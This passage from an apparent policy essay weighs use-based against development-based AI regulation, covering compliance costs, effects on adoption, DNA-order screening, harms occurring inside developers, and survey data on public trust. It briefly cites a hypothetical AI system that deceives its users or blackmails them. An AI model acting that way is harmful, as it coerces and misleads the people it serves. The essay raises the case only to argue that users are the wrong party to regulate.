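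A rule's definitions can greatly change its cost. In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its proposed rules on automated decisions, mainly by limiting them to technology that replaces human judgement rather than assisting it. The agency estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. By comparison, ten frontier developers paying the invented figure of $6 million each would spend $60 million a year. The two kinds of rule address different harms, so the cheaper one isn't necessarily better value, but use-based rules clearly don't always cost less.

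A rule's effect on adoption may matter more than the paperwork it requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology often come more from its wide adoption than from its invention. Adoption tends to go best when many people experiment. If every new use needs an impact assessment, senior managers will probably want to approve each one, and a nurse or an accountant with a good idea may not bother to ask.

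Ding's argument also counts against the other approaches, though usually less. A licensing delay keeps a new model from all potential users, but only until the regulator approves it. People can then try thousands of uses without further approval.

### The best case for regulating use

Even so, a large advantage of use-based rules is that they can work no matter which model somebody uses. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends looking at the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a particular use, and strengthening whatever already limits that harm. For example, a legislature worried about biological weapons could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening would still help if the attacker used a foreign open-weight model that no American licensing law could have stopped.

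Use-based rules also put duties on the people who know how a model is used. A bank can check whether its loan model rejects too many good applicants, while the model's developer may not know that the bank is using it for loans.

In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue that hard guarantees of good behaviour from the technology itself are practically impossible. They base this on several years of building DBOT, a set of AI agents that estimates what companies are worth. They want legislation and self-monitoring by companies to limit how people use AI and the consequences of that use. This is reasonable for a tool like DBOT, since an investment firm can require a person to check a valuation before anyone trades on it.

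Regulating how AI is used works less well for harm that happens before anyone outside the developer uses the model. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) makes this point about the attacks in the summer of 2026, which hit Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. A legislature could count a developer's own tests as a "use", but the rule would then in effect regulate developers.

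Users also can't do much about a model that deceives them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that blackmails its own users, who would be the wrong people to regulate. Although a16z is right that fraud is illegal whatever tool the criminal uses, the hammer is a bad comparison for the most dangerous models. American law has separate rules for making and storing explosives because punishing the bomber afterwards isn't enough.

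### Do credible rules increase adoption?

Regulation might also help innovation by making customers more willing to use AI. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if businesses believe trust is a problem.

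The same survey found that 66% of people already used AI regularly. Many of them must be using systems they don't fully trust, so distrust seems to be a small obstacle to everyday use. It is probably a bigger obstacle for a hospital or a bank, which could be sued if a model fails and usually can't inspect the developer's safeguards. An independent audit might persuade such a customer to buy, especially from a start-up without a reputation. The gain could be large, but a survey of attitudes can't show how many customers would change their behaviour.

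Rules can also reduce trust in the supply of AI, as the Fable 5 shutdown probably did for businesses that relied on the model.

The trust argument supports some use-based rules better than it supports frontier laws. Before a hospital lets a model read scans, it wants to know how often the model misses a tumour. A standard for medical software might help with that, but a safety framework about biological weapons won't.
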